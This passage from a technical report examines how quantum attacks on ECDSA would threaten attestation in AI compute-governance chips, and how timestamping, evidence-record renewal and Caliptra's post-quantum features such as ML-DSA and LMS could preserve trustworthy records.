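Suppose a forger can compute a private key from the matching public key, as Shor's algorithm would allow on a large enough quantum computer. What the forger gains depends on whose key it is.

With the manufacturer's firmware key, a forger can sign firmware that every chip in the fleet will run. An owner could install a version that ignores usage limits, and an intruder in the update system could disable a rival's chips. The measurement gives some protection because it depends on hashes, and the forged firmware's hash will not be on the verifier's list. But if the forged firmware can use the device key directly, it can sign a report that contains an approved measurement. The forged firmware may also block updates and remain on the chip after everyone has stopped using the broken algorithm.

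A forger who recovers an authority's private key can also sign licences and updates. A fresh nonce doesn't prevent this, because the forger can sign a licence over any nonce the chip issues. Where a chip requires *k* of *n* signatures, the forger has to break *k* keys instead of one. In Petrie and Aarne's design, an update can also replace the list of signers, so a forger who succeeded in forging one update could lock out the real authorities.

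A forger who has the endorsement key can create credentials for chips that don't exist. They generate a key pair on a laptop and certify it as belonging to a genuine accelerator, and the laptop then passes every check of the certificate chain. An owner could use such laptops to report approved work from a declared data centre while training a model on undeclared accelerators elsewhere. A verifier that had listed every genuine device key before the break could reject any key not on the list.

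A forger gains much less from a device key. With it, they can sign false reports that hide whatever one real chip runs, but they have to start again for the next chip.

| Key the forger breaks | What the forger can produce | Reach in the example fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's firmware key | Firmware that chips accept | All one million chips |
| *k* of the licence or update keys | Licences, new rules, new signers | All one million chips |
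| Manufacturer's endorsement key | Any number of invented chips | Every verifier that trusts the manufacturer |
| An auditor's key for signing records | Altered history | Every record that the auditor signed |
| One device key | False reports, new or backdated | One chip, which signs 2,922 reports in its life |

Web browsers rely on similar chains of certificates, and a recent failure shows how much damage an exposed issuer's key can do. In *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, Helme (October 2026) described recovering private keys that belonged to eMudhra, a company that certifies websites. The keys included the numbers 4, 56 and 115. According to Tom's Hardware's *Leaked private keys for eight CA certificates*, the eight keys would let an attacker impersonate any website, and older devices may remain vulnerable after the fixes. Although nobody had broken an algorithm,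 the result for anyone relying on those certificates was the same as if someone had.

Browser makers also protect issuers' keys first. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announces that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will reject website certificates if any issuer above them uses a P-256 key. Google only "strongly" encourages websites to replace their own P-256 keys. According to Hurst's *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (2026), the change affects about one in four unexpired certificates, but nearly all of them will expire before the deadline.

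Systems with longer-lived certificates cannot switch algorithms as easily. Hurst (2026) found in *Where else does P-256 live?* that 16 of the 19 root certificates behind American caller ID use P-256, and all 16 are valid until 2035 or later. A chip's endorsement is more like these than like a website's certificate, because it has to last as long as the chip.

### The cost of breaking one key or a million

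The first quantum computers able to break ECDSA may take days to break each key. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) estimates about ten days per key for the Caltech and Oratomic machine, which uses neutral atoms. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) cites estimates of 26 days for a machine with 20,000 trapped-ion qubits and nine hours for one with 126,133 "cat" qubits, a type that suppresses one kind of error. Google's estimate in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) is only minutes, because it assumes faster hardware. The table uses ten minutes as an example for this faster hardware and applies each figure to the fleet of one million chips.

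| Design | Time per key | Device keys broken in eight years | Time to break all one million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trapped ions | 26 days | 112 | 71,000 years |
| Neutral atoms | 10 days | 292 | 27,000 years |
| Cat qubits | 9 hours | 7,792 | 1,030 years |
| Fast hardware | 10 minutes | 420,768 | 19 years |

A forger who spent ten days breaking the endorsement key on the neutral-atom machine could fake any number of chips. Breaking a device key would also take ten days, but would compromise only one chip in a million. In *A Cryptography Engineer's Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines*, Valsorda (2026) makes the general point that a single broken key per month "can be catastrophic". He also warns that the keys and roots behind hardware attestation are not post-quantum, and in April 2026 he had heard of no progress in replacing them.

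RSA would not protect the manufacturer. Breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key would take 97 days on a larger neutral-atom machine with 102,000 qubits, or 3.14 days on a machine with 22,593 cat qubits. Even 97 days would be worthwhile to a forger if the key covers a whole fleet.

The effort needed to attack device keys protects them only temporarily. A forger with three of the fastest machines could recover every device key in the fleet in just over six years. A mathematical attack that needs little computation and runs on ordinary computers could remove this protection entirely. Manufacturers should therefore change their own keys first, but they must eventually change the device keys too.

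### Who would forge, and who would only allege it

An owner hiding a violation wants many chips to look compliant at once, which usually requires one of the manufacturer's keys. If auditors rarely read the logs, the owner can instead wait until the algorithm is broken, then rewrite the old records before anyone asks for them.

A state that wants to fabricate another state's violation may need to break only one device key, because a single report showing a forbidden training run on a rival's chip could be enough for an accusation. This is one of the few cases where ten days spent breaking a device key would be worth the expense. The nonce does not prevent this, since the accuser can choose it and claim to have sent it to the chip at the time.

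In the third case, which requires no computer, a signatory whose chips have truthfully reported a violation can claim that somebody forged the reports. It only has to persuade others that forgery was possible, and it can make the same argument about all 2.9 billion of the fleet's reports. Official warnings, like the American one of 2 December, could help it do so. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agencies behind that warning saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but a state trying to disown its reports could leave that out.

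The owner and the accusing state benefit from a secret break, because verifiers go on accepting the algorithm, while the signatory benefits from a publicly known break or even a rumour of one.

Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to be tamper-evident, like the seals and cameras nuclear inspectors use, rather than tamper-proof. Signatures meet that standard poorly once the scheme is broken, because a forger with the right private key can produce signatures exactly as valid as the chip's own. An inspector then needs other evidence to tell them apart. The most useful evidence is the date, because a report that existed before anyone could forge it must be genuine.

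### How to prove that a record is old

A signature doesn't show when it was made, so a forger in 2036 can date a report 2029 as easily as the chip could have. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, solve this by having a third party date the document and its signature together. If that date is before the break, the signature remains good evidence however badly the signature scheme fails later.

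The simplest method is a trusted timestamp. The owner of a record sends its hash to a timestamping authority, which adds the date and time, signs the result and returns it. The authority never sees the record, so a developer can date a training log and keep it confidential. But a dishonest authority could sign a false date, and its signatures are as vulnerable to a mathematical break as the chip's.

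Haber and Stornetta reduce the need for trust by linking each timestamp to the one before. The certificate for request number *n* is

*C*(*n*) = ( *n*, *t*(*n*), *id*(*n*), *y*(*n*), *L*(*n*) ),

where *t* is the time, *id* identifies the customer and *y* is the hash of the record. The last item links it to the previous request:

*L*(*n*) = ( *t*(*n*−1), *id*(*n*−1), *y*(*n*−1), H(*L*(*n*−1)) ).

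The authority cannot prepare a certificate for next week, because it does not yet know which requests will precede that certificate. To insert a record into last week's sequence, it would have to find a hash collision, since other customers already hold the later certificates. Its only remaining option is to invent a false sequence so long that a sceptic gives up checking, which is much harder if several parties who distrust one another hold copies.

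Haber and Stornetta point out that these limits on dates do not depend on signatures. In a governed fleet, anyone who had kept the hashes could therefore still verify the order of the log if ECDSA were broken, while someone who had kept only the authority's latest signature would lose that ability. In a 2026 conference talk, Aumasson lists the public logs of website certificates among the systems that fail if they rely on RSA or elliptic curves.

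They also describe a method without a central authority, in which the record's hash selects *k* witnesses at random and each signs the date. If half the possible witnesses are corrupt and *k* is 80, a forger has to try about 2^80 hashes before one selects only corrupt witnesses. But the witnesses' statements are also signatures, so if all the witnesses use the same broken scheme, the forger can sign for all 80.

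A hash tree can keep a large fleet's log small. The archive hashes the day's reports in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one value, the root, remains. Bayer and colleagues suggest printing each day's root in a newspaper, so that many libraries preserve it. To prove that a report was in the tree, its owner needs only the hash it was paired with at each level. For one million daily reports, that is about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The roots for eight years take up less than 100 kilobytes, which every party to an agreement could keep on paper.

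Timestamps show the latest date a record could have been made, but not the earliest. A verifier can establish the earliest date by including something unpredictable in the nonce, such as the previous day's root and a random number. The report must then be newer than that root and older than the next root.

None of this guarantees that a report is true. A chip running forged firmware can produce false reports, and a state that has secretly broken the device key can fabricate a report and submit it the same day. A complete log limits the second abuse. If the rules require exactly one report per chip per day, the state has to replace the genuine report with its fabricated one before the day's root is published, and the chip's owner can object at once instead of years later.

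Routine logging also makes it harder for an owner to conceal something. Haber and Stornetta observe that a company that timestamps all its documents on creation cannot later alter the incriminating ones, because it did not know at the time which they would be. A developer would be in the same position if it breached a limit by accident, or in a way that inspectors learned to detect only years later. A developer that planned the breach could still falsify the log from the start.

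### One record through two renewals

Timestamps, like signatures, become less secure over time, so an archive has to renew them. *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)*, an internet standard by Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch (2007), explains how to do this for data that people may have to keep for 30 years or more. It distinguishes between renewing a timestamp, which takes little work, and rebuilding a hash tree, which may take a lot.

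Suppose a chip in the fleet signs a report with ECDSA on 12 March 2029. The record *R* consists of the report, the chip's signature and the certificates needed to check it. That evening the archive puts the SHA-256 hash of *R* into a tree with the day's other reports, and a timestamping authority dates and signs the root, also with ECDSA, to produce the timestamp *T*1.

In June 2031 the archive expects ECDSA to be broken soon. It hashes *T*1 and obtains a new timestamp, *T*2, from an authority that signs with ML-DSA. It doesn't have to open the record to do this. The archive can put all its earlier daily timestamps into one hash tree, so a single new signature renews the whole collection.

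In 2038 researchers find signs of weakness in SHA-256. Another timestamp on *T*2 would not be enough, because *T*1 and *T*2 are connected to the record only through SHA-256. The archive chooses a new hash function, H′, and computes

*a* = H′(*R*), *b* = H′(all earlier timestamps and their tree hashes), *c* = H′(*a* ‖ *b*).

It builds a new tree from the *c* values of all its records and has an authority sign the root, which gives *T*3. An inspector in 2045 can then work backwards.

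| What the inspector relies on | How long it had to stay secure |
|---|---|
| The chip's ECDSA signature on *R* | Until *T*1, in March 2029 |
| The ECDSA signature in *T*1 | Until *T*2, in June 2031 |
| The ML-DSA signature in *T*2, and SHA-256 | Until *T*3, in 2038 |
| The signature in *T*3, and H′ | Until the inspection, in 2045 |

Even if attackers have broken ECDSA, ML-DSA and SHA-256 by 2045, the record would still be good evidence. The archive only has to monitor the algorithms in its most recent timestamp. Software for this already exists. *Class ERSEvidenceRecord*, a documentation page for the Bouncy Castle cryptographic library, describes support for both kinds of renewal.

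The second renewal requires the archive to read every record again. If each record is five kilobytes, the fleet's 2.9 billion records take up about 15 terabytes, which fits on one hard disk. Memory snapshots are much larger, and one 80-gigabyte snapshot from each chip would total 80 petabytes. If the developer had kept only the snapshots' hashes, nobody could renew them.

In 1991, Haber and Stornetta mistakenly proposed renewing only the old timestamp certificate. The following year, with Bayer, they explained that this fails if the old hash function breaks, because a different document could then match the renewed certificate. The new timestamp has to cover the document as well.

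Gondrom and colleagues note that a timestamp over encrypted data covers only those exact encrypted bits, so a confidential archive cannot move to a stronger cipher without losing the proof of when its records existed. They mention that a notary could supervise the re-encryption. States that want to keep their training records secret for decades may do better to timestamp the unencrypted record, which reveals only a hash, and encrypt the stored copy separately.

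### When the renewal comes too late

Suppose a state had secretly been able to break ECDSA since January 2031, five months before the first renewal. During those months it could recover the timestamping authority's private key and forge a timestamp dated March 2029. *T*2 would show only that *T*1 existed in June 2031, and *T*1 could have been forged by then. Every ECDSA timestamp since the fleet went on sale would be in doubt, not only those from the five months, because a forger could have written any date.

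Copies of the daily roots would save most of these records. A forged timestamp for 12 March 2029 would need a root that differed from the one other parties recorded that day. This is a strong reason to publish the roots from the beginning, even while everyone trusts the authority, because nobody can go back and distribute them after a break.

A weakened hash function threatens the roots too, and the damage depends on which property fails. Collision resistance usually fails first. An attacker who can find collisions still cannot replace a record someone else wrote, but an owner could prepare two memory snapshots with the same hash, log that hash, and decide years later which one to show an inspector. Snapshots the owner logged before anyone could find collisions remain safe. SHA-1 has stayed at roughly this stage, and Valsorda notes that it kept its pre-image resistance after losing collision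 resistance.

Haber and Stornetta find it somewhat reassuring that a useful collision needs two meaningful documents. A short report in a fixed format gives an attacker few bytes to alter, but firmware and memory snapshots contain many bytes that nobody reads. The forged MD5 certificate of 2008 showed that attackers can find enough room even in structured files.

If second pre-image resistance fails as well, anyone can replace any record with another that has the same hash. The linked log, the trees and the published roots would all still match the false version. Only someone who had kept a complete copy of the original, or had already renewed it under a sound hash function, could show the difference.

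Gondrom and colleagues anticipate that people may learn of a break only after it has happened. They recommend keeping at least two separate evidence records, with different hash functions and with timestamping authorities that use different signature algorithms. They note that a broken algorithm can affect many authorities at once, whereas a stolen key affects one. For the example fleet, a second tree with another 256-bit hash function would add 32 bytes a day to the roots that each party must keep.

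## Which parts of a chip can change their algorithm after it is sold?

Different parts of a chip handle the five jobs, and some are much easier to change than others. The code that checks firmware at boot is built into the silicon at the factory, but the manufacturer can replace most other firmware at any time. A certificate is only a file, and the verifier is a program on someone else's server. The table lists the layers from hardest to easiest to change.

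| Layer | What can change after sale | Who can change it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boot code in read-only memory | Nothing | Nobody | The factory makes it with the chip |
| Fuses | Blank bits, once each | Firmware that the chip maker authorises | The number of blank bits |
| Cryptographic circuits | Nothing, though firmware can stop using them | Nobody | Each circuit serves one algorithm or a few |
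| Updatable firmware | Almost anything, including new algorithms | Manufacturer, often with the owner's consent | Memory, speed and access to secret keys |
| Certificates | Everything except the key they vouch for | Manufacturer or owner | Storage and message size |
| Verifier's software | Everything | Verifier | Agreement with the chip on formats |

Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that chip makers can build into their own processors and accelerators. It starts before most of the chip, checks its own firmware, holds the device keys and signs attestations. Microsoft, AMD, Google and NVIDIA established the project in 2022, according to the Microsoft post *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025). The complete version has 1,640,145 logic gates, about 62 per cent of them in cryptographic circuits and key storage. Its developers publish the circuits, boot code and fuse layout, so outsiders can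 work out what a manufacturer could still change after selling a chip.

### Boot code and the firmware check

A fuse is a bit of on-chip memory that can change from 0 to 1 but never back. Fuses are scarce and an ML-DSA public key takes up 2,592 bytes, so Caliptra stores a 384-bit hash in fuses rather than the manufacturer's keys themselves. The hash covers two lists. One identifies up to four elliptic-curve keys, and the other identifies up to four ML-DSA keys or up to 32 keys for LMS, a signature scheme built only from a hash function.

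The keys and signatures themselves arrive with each firmware image. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the boot-code specification from the consortium that maintains the project, describes the check:

1. The boot code hashes the two lists with SHA-384 and compares the result with the fuses.
2. It takes one elliptic-curve key and one post-quantum key from the image and confirms that each is on its list.
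3. It confirms that no fuse has revoked either key.
4. It verifies the manufacturer's ECDSA signature on the image's header, then the LMS or ML-DSA signature on the same header. It does the same with a pair of signatures from the chip's owner.
5. The header contains the hash of a table of contents, which contains the hashes of the firmware. The boot code follows these down and compares each with the actual data.
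6. It compares the firmware's security version number with the minimum in the fuses.

If any step fails, the chip rejects the image. Step 4 uses a both-must-verify signature, which consists of two signatures on the same data, made with different schemes, that must both be valid. A forger who recovered the manufacturer's ECDSA key with a quantum computer would still need to forge the other signature. Boot code that nobody can change can therefore keep rejecting forged images after one of its two schemes is broken.

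However, nobody can add another signature scheme. The image format reserves 4,628 bytes for a post-quantum signature, one byte more than ML-DSA needs at its highest security level. The smallest signature in SLH-DSA, a hash-based standard, takes 7,856 bytes. Even if it fit, the boot code could not check it.

Caliptra's firmware check has no second hash function either. It uses SHA-384 for the fused hash, the key lists and the firmware hashes. SHA-384 is the only algorithm whose failure would by itself defeat the check, because if it lost its second pre-image resistance, a forger could keep the manufacturer's genuine signatures and replace the firmware they cover. SHA-384 does have a very wide margin of safety. Even a quantum computer running the best general search would need about 2^192 steps to find a second pre-image.

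Newer firmware often runs on older boot code. A compatibility table that Antmicro, an engineering company, hosts with a copy of Caliptra's documentation lists version 1.2 firmware as compatible with version 1.0 boot code and circuits, although a few features need newer boot code. Version 2.0 introduced ML-DSA signatures on firmware, and the table lists its firmware as compatible only with version 2.0 boot code and circuits. A chip with Caliptra 1.x therefore cannot start checking ML-DSA signatures at boot through a firmware update.

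### What the fuses permit, and when they run out

| Fuse field | Bits | What it permits | When it runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the key lists | 384 | One fixed set of keys | As soon as the factory sets it |
| Elliptic-curve revocation | 4 | Revoking any of four keys | After three, because the chip needs one to boot |
| LMS revocation | 32 | Revoking any of 32 keys | After 31 |
| ML-DSA revocation | 4 | Revoking any of four keys | After three |
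| Firmware version | 128 | Raising the minimum version | After 128 increases |

The revocation masks let the manufacturer replace a key but not the algorithm. If someone steals the current ECDSA key, the manufacturer can sign new firmware with the next key on the list and burn the fuse that revokes the old one. If ECDSA is broken, all four keys become insecure at once. Revoking all four would stop the chip from ever starting again, because the boot code requires a valid ECDSA signature. The manufacturer has to leave the broken check in place and rely on the post-quantum signature that is also checked.

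LMS has more keys, 32 in all, which in practice are a reserve against theft or loss. Each LMS key is a tree of one-time keys, so it can make only a limited number of signatures. Signing twice with the same one-time key would let a forger sign other messages. Caliptra's main specification, revised in July 2025, gives each tree a height of 15, enough for 2^15, or 32,768, signatures (CHIPS Alliance, 2025). A manufacturer that signed one release a week would take 630 years to use up a single tree.

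The 128-bit version field allows only 128 increases. A binary counter would have to turn some 1s back into 0s, which fuses cannot do, so CHIPS Alliance defines the field as a bitmap in which each increase uses up one bit. This allows an average of 16 increases a year over the example fleet's eight-year life, which should be enough because the manufacturer raises the number only when chips must reject older releases. Once the field is full, the chip still runs new firmware but cannot distinguish it from any earlier release numbered 128. An owner could then roll back to a faulty release with that number unless the manufacturer revoked the key that signed it.

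Burning a separate fuse turns off the version check. Some chip makers want this option because another component manages their firmware. The owner of a governed chip might burn the fuse to run firmware that the check would reject, but the boot code includes the fuse in the chip's measurement, so a verifier can refuse any chip whose fuse has been burned.

The full Caliptra subsystem, which adds a second controller and its own fuse bank, has room for far more keys. CHIPS Alliance's *Integrator's Guide* describes 16 slots for manufacturer key hashes, each with its own revocation bits, which allows 64 elliptic-curve keys instead of four. The guide lists 16 LMS revocation bits per slot, while the boot-code specification lists 32. A slot works as long as it has at least one unrevoked elliptic-curve key and one unrevoked post-quantum key.

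Each slot also records whether its post-quantum keys are for LMS or ML-DSA, which gives the manufacturer its only real chance to change the algorithm that protects boot. It could fill the first slot with ML-DSA keys and the second with LMS keys. If the lattice cryptography behind ML-DSA were broken, the manufacturer would send firmware signed with the second set, and a signal on one of the chip's pins would make the boot code skip to the next working slot. The new firmware would then permanently mark the old slot as invalid, a step the guide describes as still under development. The change also needs a restart, because the boot code rejects a live update whose manufacturer key differs from the one the chip started with.

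It is less clear whether anyone can fill a blank slot after sale. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* lists all 16 hashes among the factory settings. But CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU) Firmware and SDK* describes a provisioning mode in which the boot code leaves higher slots unlocked so that later code can write to them. In practice, the company that builds Caliptra into its product decides whether to leave slots unlocked, and it has to decide before it locks the fuses.

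Other designs allow more or fewer changes to their keys after sale. NVIDIA's IGX boards, which are industrial computers, not data-centre accelerators, hold three boot keys. NVIDIA's *Revoke a Fused PKC Key* describes the third as not revocable, so anyone who stole it could sign bootable firmware for as long as the board worked. On NVIDIA's Jetson boards, the customer must burn all three keys at the start to be able to revoke any of them, according to *PKC Key Revocation*. OpenTitan, another open root of trust, keeps its record of key slots writable, and its *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)* describes how a slot can go from blank to provisioned to revoked in the field.

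Anyone who can burn a chip's fuses can permanently disable it by revoking every key. CHIPS Alliance therefore requires chip makers to control who programs fuses in the field, but lets them choose the method. For a governed fleet, the ability to burn fuses needs as much protection as the firmware key, because an intruder could use it to permanently disable a million accelerators.

### Adams Bridge, a circuit that nobody can patch

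Adams Bridge is the Caliptra circuit that generates ML-DSA keys, signs and verifies. It follows a fixed sequence of operations and has no program to replace. In *Why “Adams Bridge” Leaks*, a talk at a hardware security conference, Saarinen (2025) pointed out that this makes updates and patches impossible. CHIPS Alliance explains that the circuit supports only ML-DSA-87, the largest of the three standard sizes, because US rules for national security systems allow no other. This fits CIRG's advice after November's attack on structured lattices. But if NIST increased the parameters, the circuit could not support the new ones.

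Silicon area is not a serious obstacle to including such circuits. The protected version occupies 0.114 square millimetres in a 5-nanometre process, about 1/7,000 of the H100's 814 square millimetres.

Adams Bridge is also faster than attestation needs. *Adams Bridge Accelerator* (Bisheh-Niasar, Karabulut and colleagues, 2026) reports 26 microseconds to generate a key, 61 to sign and 31 to verify. The signing figure seems to be a best case. ML-DSA discards candidate signatures that would reveal something about the private key, and Saarinen calculates that each attempt has a 26 per cent chance of success. His average for signing is 139,150 clock cycles, or 232 microseconds at the clock speed used in *Adams Bridge Accelerator*. By either figure, a programmable circuit a hundred times slower would still be fast enough for a chip that signs one report a day.

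The published criticism concerns leakage through power consumption. A circuit uses slightly more power when more of its bits change, so someone who measures its power over many signatures may be able to work out the private key. Saarinen recounts that researchers at Florida Atlantic University did this with about 10,000 measurements of an October 2024 version of Adams Bridge running on a programmable test chip.

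The standard defence is masking. The circuit splits each secret number *x* into two random-looking shares,

*x* = *x*0 + *x*1 (mod *q*),

and computes on the shares separately, so that a perfect measurement of either one reveals nothing about *x*. For ML-DSA, *q* is 8,380,417. Masking is harder here than for RSA or elliptic curves because ML-DSA combines many dissimilar steps, each of which needs its own protected version.

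Adams Bridge 1.0, from May 2025, masked only two of these steps. Saarinen simulated the circuit and compared 11,000 signing runs, some with a fixed private key and some with random ones. The test statistic reached 185.5 when the circuit unpacked the unmasked private key, and engineers usually treat anything above 4.5 as evidence of leakage. He cautioned that leakage does not necessarily mean an attacker can recover the key, and that the circuit handles so many bits at once that an attacker learns little about any one of them.

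He also found a flaw in how firmware used the circuit. After verifying a signature, Adams Bridge returns 64 bytes, and the firmware accepts the signature if those bytes match the signature's first 64 bytes. When the circuit stopped early on a malformed signature, it returned 64 zero bytes, so a forged signature that began with 64 zero bytes would have matched for any message and any key. Caliptra's developers had added a check for this in March 2025. If the flaw had been found after chips with that boot code went on sale, nobody could have corrected the boot code, and the ECDSA signature would have been the only real protection.

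CHIPS Alliance (2025) released version 2.1 of Caliptra on 15 October 2025. It contains Adams Bridge 2.0, which adds ML-KEM (a post-quantum method for agreeing on encryption keys) and further countermeasures against leakage. Bisheh-Niasar and colleagues describe masking, shuffling the order of operations, and making their timing independent of the secret. In tests with up to a million measurements, they found that they had eliminated first-order leakage in "critical datapaths". An attacker can exploit this kind of leakage without combining measurements from several moments.

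That qualification leaves room for dispute. *Partial Number Theoretic Transform Masking in Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC) Hardware* (April 2026) focuses on the layers that Adams Bridge leaves unmasked and finds a gap between the designers' implied security estimates and what published research supports. Karabulut and Azarderakhsh (2026) estimate that masking takes about six times the area, which gave the designers a reason to limit it. The same paper proposes a much smaller masked circuit for one of the steps.

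The dispute matters more for compute governance than for an ordinary cloud company. CHIPS Alliance argues that only extremely resourceful attackers could pick out Caliptra's signal, because Caliptra is a tiny part of a large, electrically noisy chip. A state hiding a training run would be such an attacker, and would have its own chips in its own laboratory, though it would still have to extract the device keys chip by chip. The improvements in version 2.1 are changes to the circuit, so they cannot be applied to chips that already contain version 2.0.

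OpenTitan's developers are working on a more flexible design. lowRISC's *A side channel hardened hardware accelerated implementation of ML DSA in OpenTitan* describes ML-DSA as a program on a cryptographic coprocessor, with secret values masked throughout by splitting them into two shares. The proposed hardware would supply basic masking operations that suffice for nearly every known masked computation, so developers could fix a leak or add an algorithm by changing the program.

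### How a chip derives a new key from an old secret

Caliptra does not store a separate private key for each algorithm. It computes its keys at every cold start from one secret, using a standard method called DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine). The factory burns a random 512-bit value *U* into the fuses in scrambled form, and only Caliptra's hardware can unscramble it. The boot code then uses a key derivation function, KDF, built from a hash function:

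*C*1 = KDF(*U*, "idevid_cdi")

ECDSA seed = KDF(*C*1, "idevid_ecc_key")

ML-DSA seed = KDF(*C*1, "idevid_mldsa_key")

Each seed determines one key pair. The labels in quotation marks make the two seeds unrelated, even though both come from *C*1. The function also works in only one direction, so a forger who computed the ECDSA private key from its public key could not use it to recover *C*1 or the ML-DSA key.

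These are the factory identity keys, and further layers follow. The boot code mixes *C*1 with up to 256 bits that the owner can burn in, which gives a secret *C*2 and a pair of keys for that owner. It then mixes in the measurement *m* of the first firmware:

*C*3 = KDF(*C*2, "alias_fmc_cdi", *m*).

That firmware derives secrets for the next firmware in the same way. Before passing control, each stage withholds or erases any secrets the next stage should not have, and uses its own keys to certify the next stage's keys. Different firmware produces a different *m* and therefore different keys, so malicious firmware cannot simply compute the approved version's keys.

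Firmware needs only a new label to create a key of a new type. For example, it could derive a seed with the label "new_scheme_key" and generate a key pair for an algorithm that did not exist when the factory made the chip. It could do this only for the upper layers, because the boot code derives the factory key, the owner's key and the first firmware key only for ECDSA and ML-DSA-87. An existing key would therefore have to certify the new one, or the manufacturer would have to issue a new endorsement for it.

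The memory and time needed to run ML-DSA in software are manageable. In 2022, Joppe Bos, Joost Renes and Amber Sprenkels fitted the recommended size of Dilithium, the scheme that became ML-DSA, into less than seven kilobytes of working memory for signing and less than three for verification. Signing in software takes on the order of ten million processor cycles on a small microcontroller. At Caliptra's 400 megahertz that would be about 25 milliseconds, which would hardly matter for daily reports.

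A chip can gain a new algorithm by update but protect the new key less well than the old one. Caliptra confines *U* and everything derived from it to a key vault that feeds the cryptographic circuits directly, and firmware normally handles only references to keys. The chip has no circuit for a new algorithm, so software running it would need the seed in ordinary memory, if the hardware released it at all. The firmware could instead generate an unrelated random key, but that key would also sit in ordinary memory. Either way, a firmware flaw could expose the new key, and the software would need its own masking against power measurements.

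### Certificates and the verifier

CHIPS Alliance describes Caliptra's factory certificate, which expires on 31 December 9999, as non-renewable, though that description fits the key better than the certificate. The key cannot change because it depends on fuses and boot code, but anyone whom verifiers trust can issue another certificate for it, with any signature algorithm. The specification allows owners to do this through their own certificate authority. A manufacturer whose ECDSA root key was at risk could also sign new certificates for its existing chips with a different scheme, without changing the chips. That would protect the endorsement, but not the attestations if the chip's own key still used ECDSA.

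Size is the main limit. A Caliptra report needs at least six certificates, from the manufacturer's authority down to the key that signs the report. Each contains a public key and a signature, which together take up 192 bytes for ECDSA on the P-384 curve and 7,219 bytes for ML-DSA-87. Six certificates need at least 1,152 bytes with ECDSA and 43,314 with ML-DSA. With the signature on the report itself, an ML-DSA record comes to about 48 kilobytes, and the fleet's 2.9 billion reports would take up 140 terabytes instead of the 15 estimated earlier. An archive could avoid most of this storage by keeping only one copy of each certificate.

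The algorithm is harder to change for certificates that the chip issues to itself. To keep its code simple, Caliptra fills in fixed-length templates instead of using general software for writing certificates. A new algorithm requires new templates, which firmware can supply for the upper layers but not for the layers in the boot code.

The verifier's software has none of these constraints. It runs on ordinary servers, and its operator can add or reject an algorithm the same day. But the verifier can only check what the chip can produce, so rejecting the only algorithm an old chip supports excludes that chip from the system.

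### What chips in service use today

Large chip makers built their first generations of server attestation on elliptic curves. NVIDIA's H100 signs its reports with ECDSA on P-384. AMD's server processors do the same under SEV-SNP, which isolates customers' virtual machines from the cloud operator. AMD's own keys, higher in the certificate chain, use 4,096-bit RSA. Intel's equivalent, TDX, uses ECDSA on P-256. Shor's algorithm would break all of these, which supports Valsorda's warning about hardware attestation.

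The standards are ahead of those products. SPDM, from the industry body DMTF, defines the messages a device uses to present its certificates and signed measurements. Version 1.4, from 2025, adds ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures and ML-KEM for key agreement. Earlier versions record the length of a certificate chain in 16 bits, which limits a chain to about eight ML-DSA-87 certificates. Version 1.4 allows longer chains. The TPM is a separate security chip, or an equivalent built into the processor, that stores a server's measurements and signs them. Version 1.85 of its library specification adds ML-DSA and ML-KEM. Some TPMs already protect their own firmware updates with hash-based signatures but still sign attestations with RSA or elliptic curves.

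A manufacturer can add SPDM 1.4 to chips in service if SPDM runs in updatable firmware. The new messages are useful only if the chip also has a post-quantum key to sign with, which the standard doesn't supply, and somewhere safe to store that key.

Deployed chips lag behind Caliptra's latest designs. Saarinen notes that version 1.0 is already in commercial data-centre chips, and that several semiconductor companies have announced plans to use the newer one. Version 1.0 can require an LMS signature on firmware in addition to ECDSA, but it attests with ECDSA alone. Version 2.0 added ML-DSA device keys. CHIPS Alliance lists commitments to Caliptra from Google and Microsoft for their own cloud chips and from AMD for server chips. NVIDIA helped write the specification but is not on that list. The circuit designs for version 2.1 were released in October 2025. If the one to four years that Petrie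 and Aarne allow for new security hardware applies here, chips containing version 2.1 would appear between late 2026 and late 2029.

American procurement rules may shorten that time. Saarinen explains that from 1 January 2027, new products that provide cryptographic protection for US national security systems must use the government's post-quantum suite unless they have an exemption or a waiver. The deadline gives manufacturers a commercial reason to include ML-DSA, but it does not cover accelerators for ordinary commercial customers.

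For the example fleet, which goes on sale in 2027, the choice of root of trust matters more than any later update. With Caliptra 1.x and the LMS option turned on, the fleet's million chips would still reject forged firmware after a quantum computer broke ECDSA, but a verifier could no longer tell their attestation reports from forgeries made on a laptop. Every chip built with version 2.1 would leave the factory with an ML-DSA key and a certificate for it.

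## Which signature schemes should a long-lived chip carry?

A designer settling a chip's cryptography at the end of 2026 has five main signature schemes to choose from. The table compares them at settings suited to a chip's root of trust, with sizes in bytes. For the hash-based schemes, it gives speed as the number of hashes required.

| Scheme | Security rests on | Public key | Signature | Signing | Checking | Standard |
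|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA (P-384) | Elliptic curves | 96 | 96 | Fast | Fast | FIPS 186, deprecated after 2030 |
| ML-DSA-87 | Structured lattices | 2,592 | 4,627 | 61 to 232 microseconds in Adams Bridge | 31 microseconds | FIPS 204 (2024) |
| LMS, as in Caliptra | A hash function | 48 | 1,620 | About 400 hashes, with the key tree stored | About 400 hashes | SP 800-208 (2020), for special uses |
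| SLH-DSA-256s | A hash function | 64 | 29,792 | About 3.3 million hashes | About 4,400 hashes | FIPS 205 (2024) |
| FN-DSA-1024 | Structured lattices | 1,793 | 1,280 | Fast, but needs floating-point arithmetic | Very fast | Selected in 2022, apparently unfinished |

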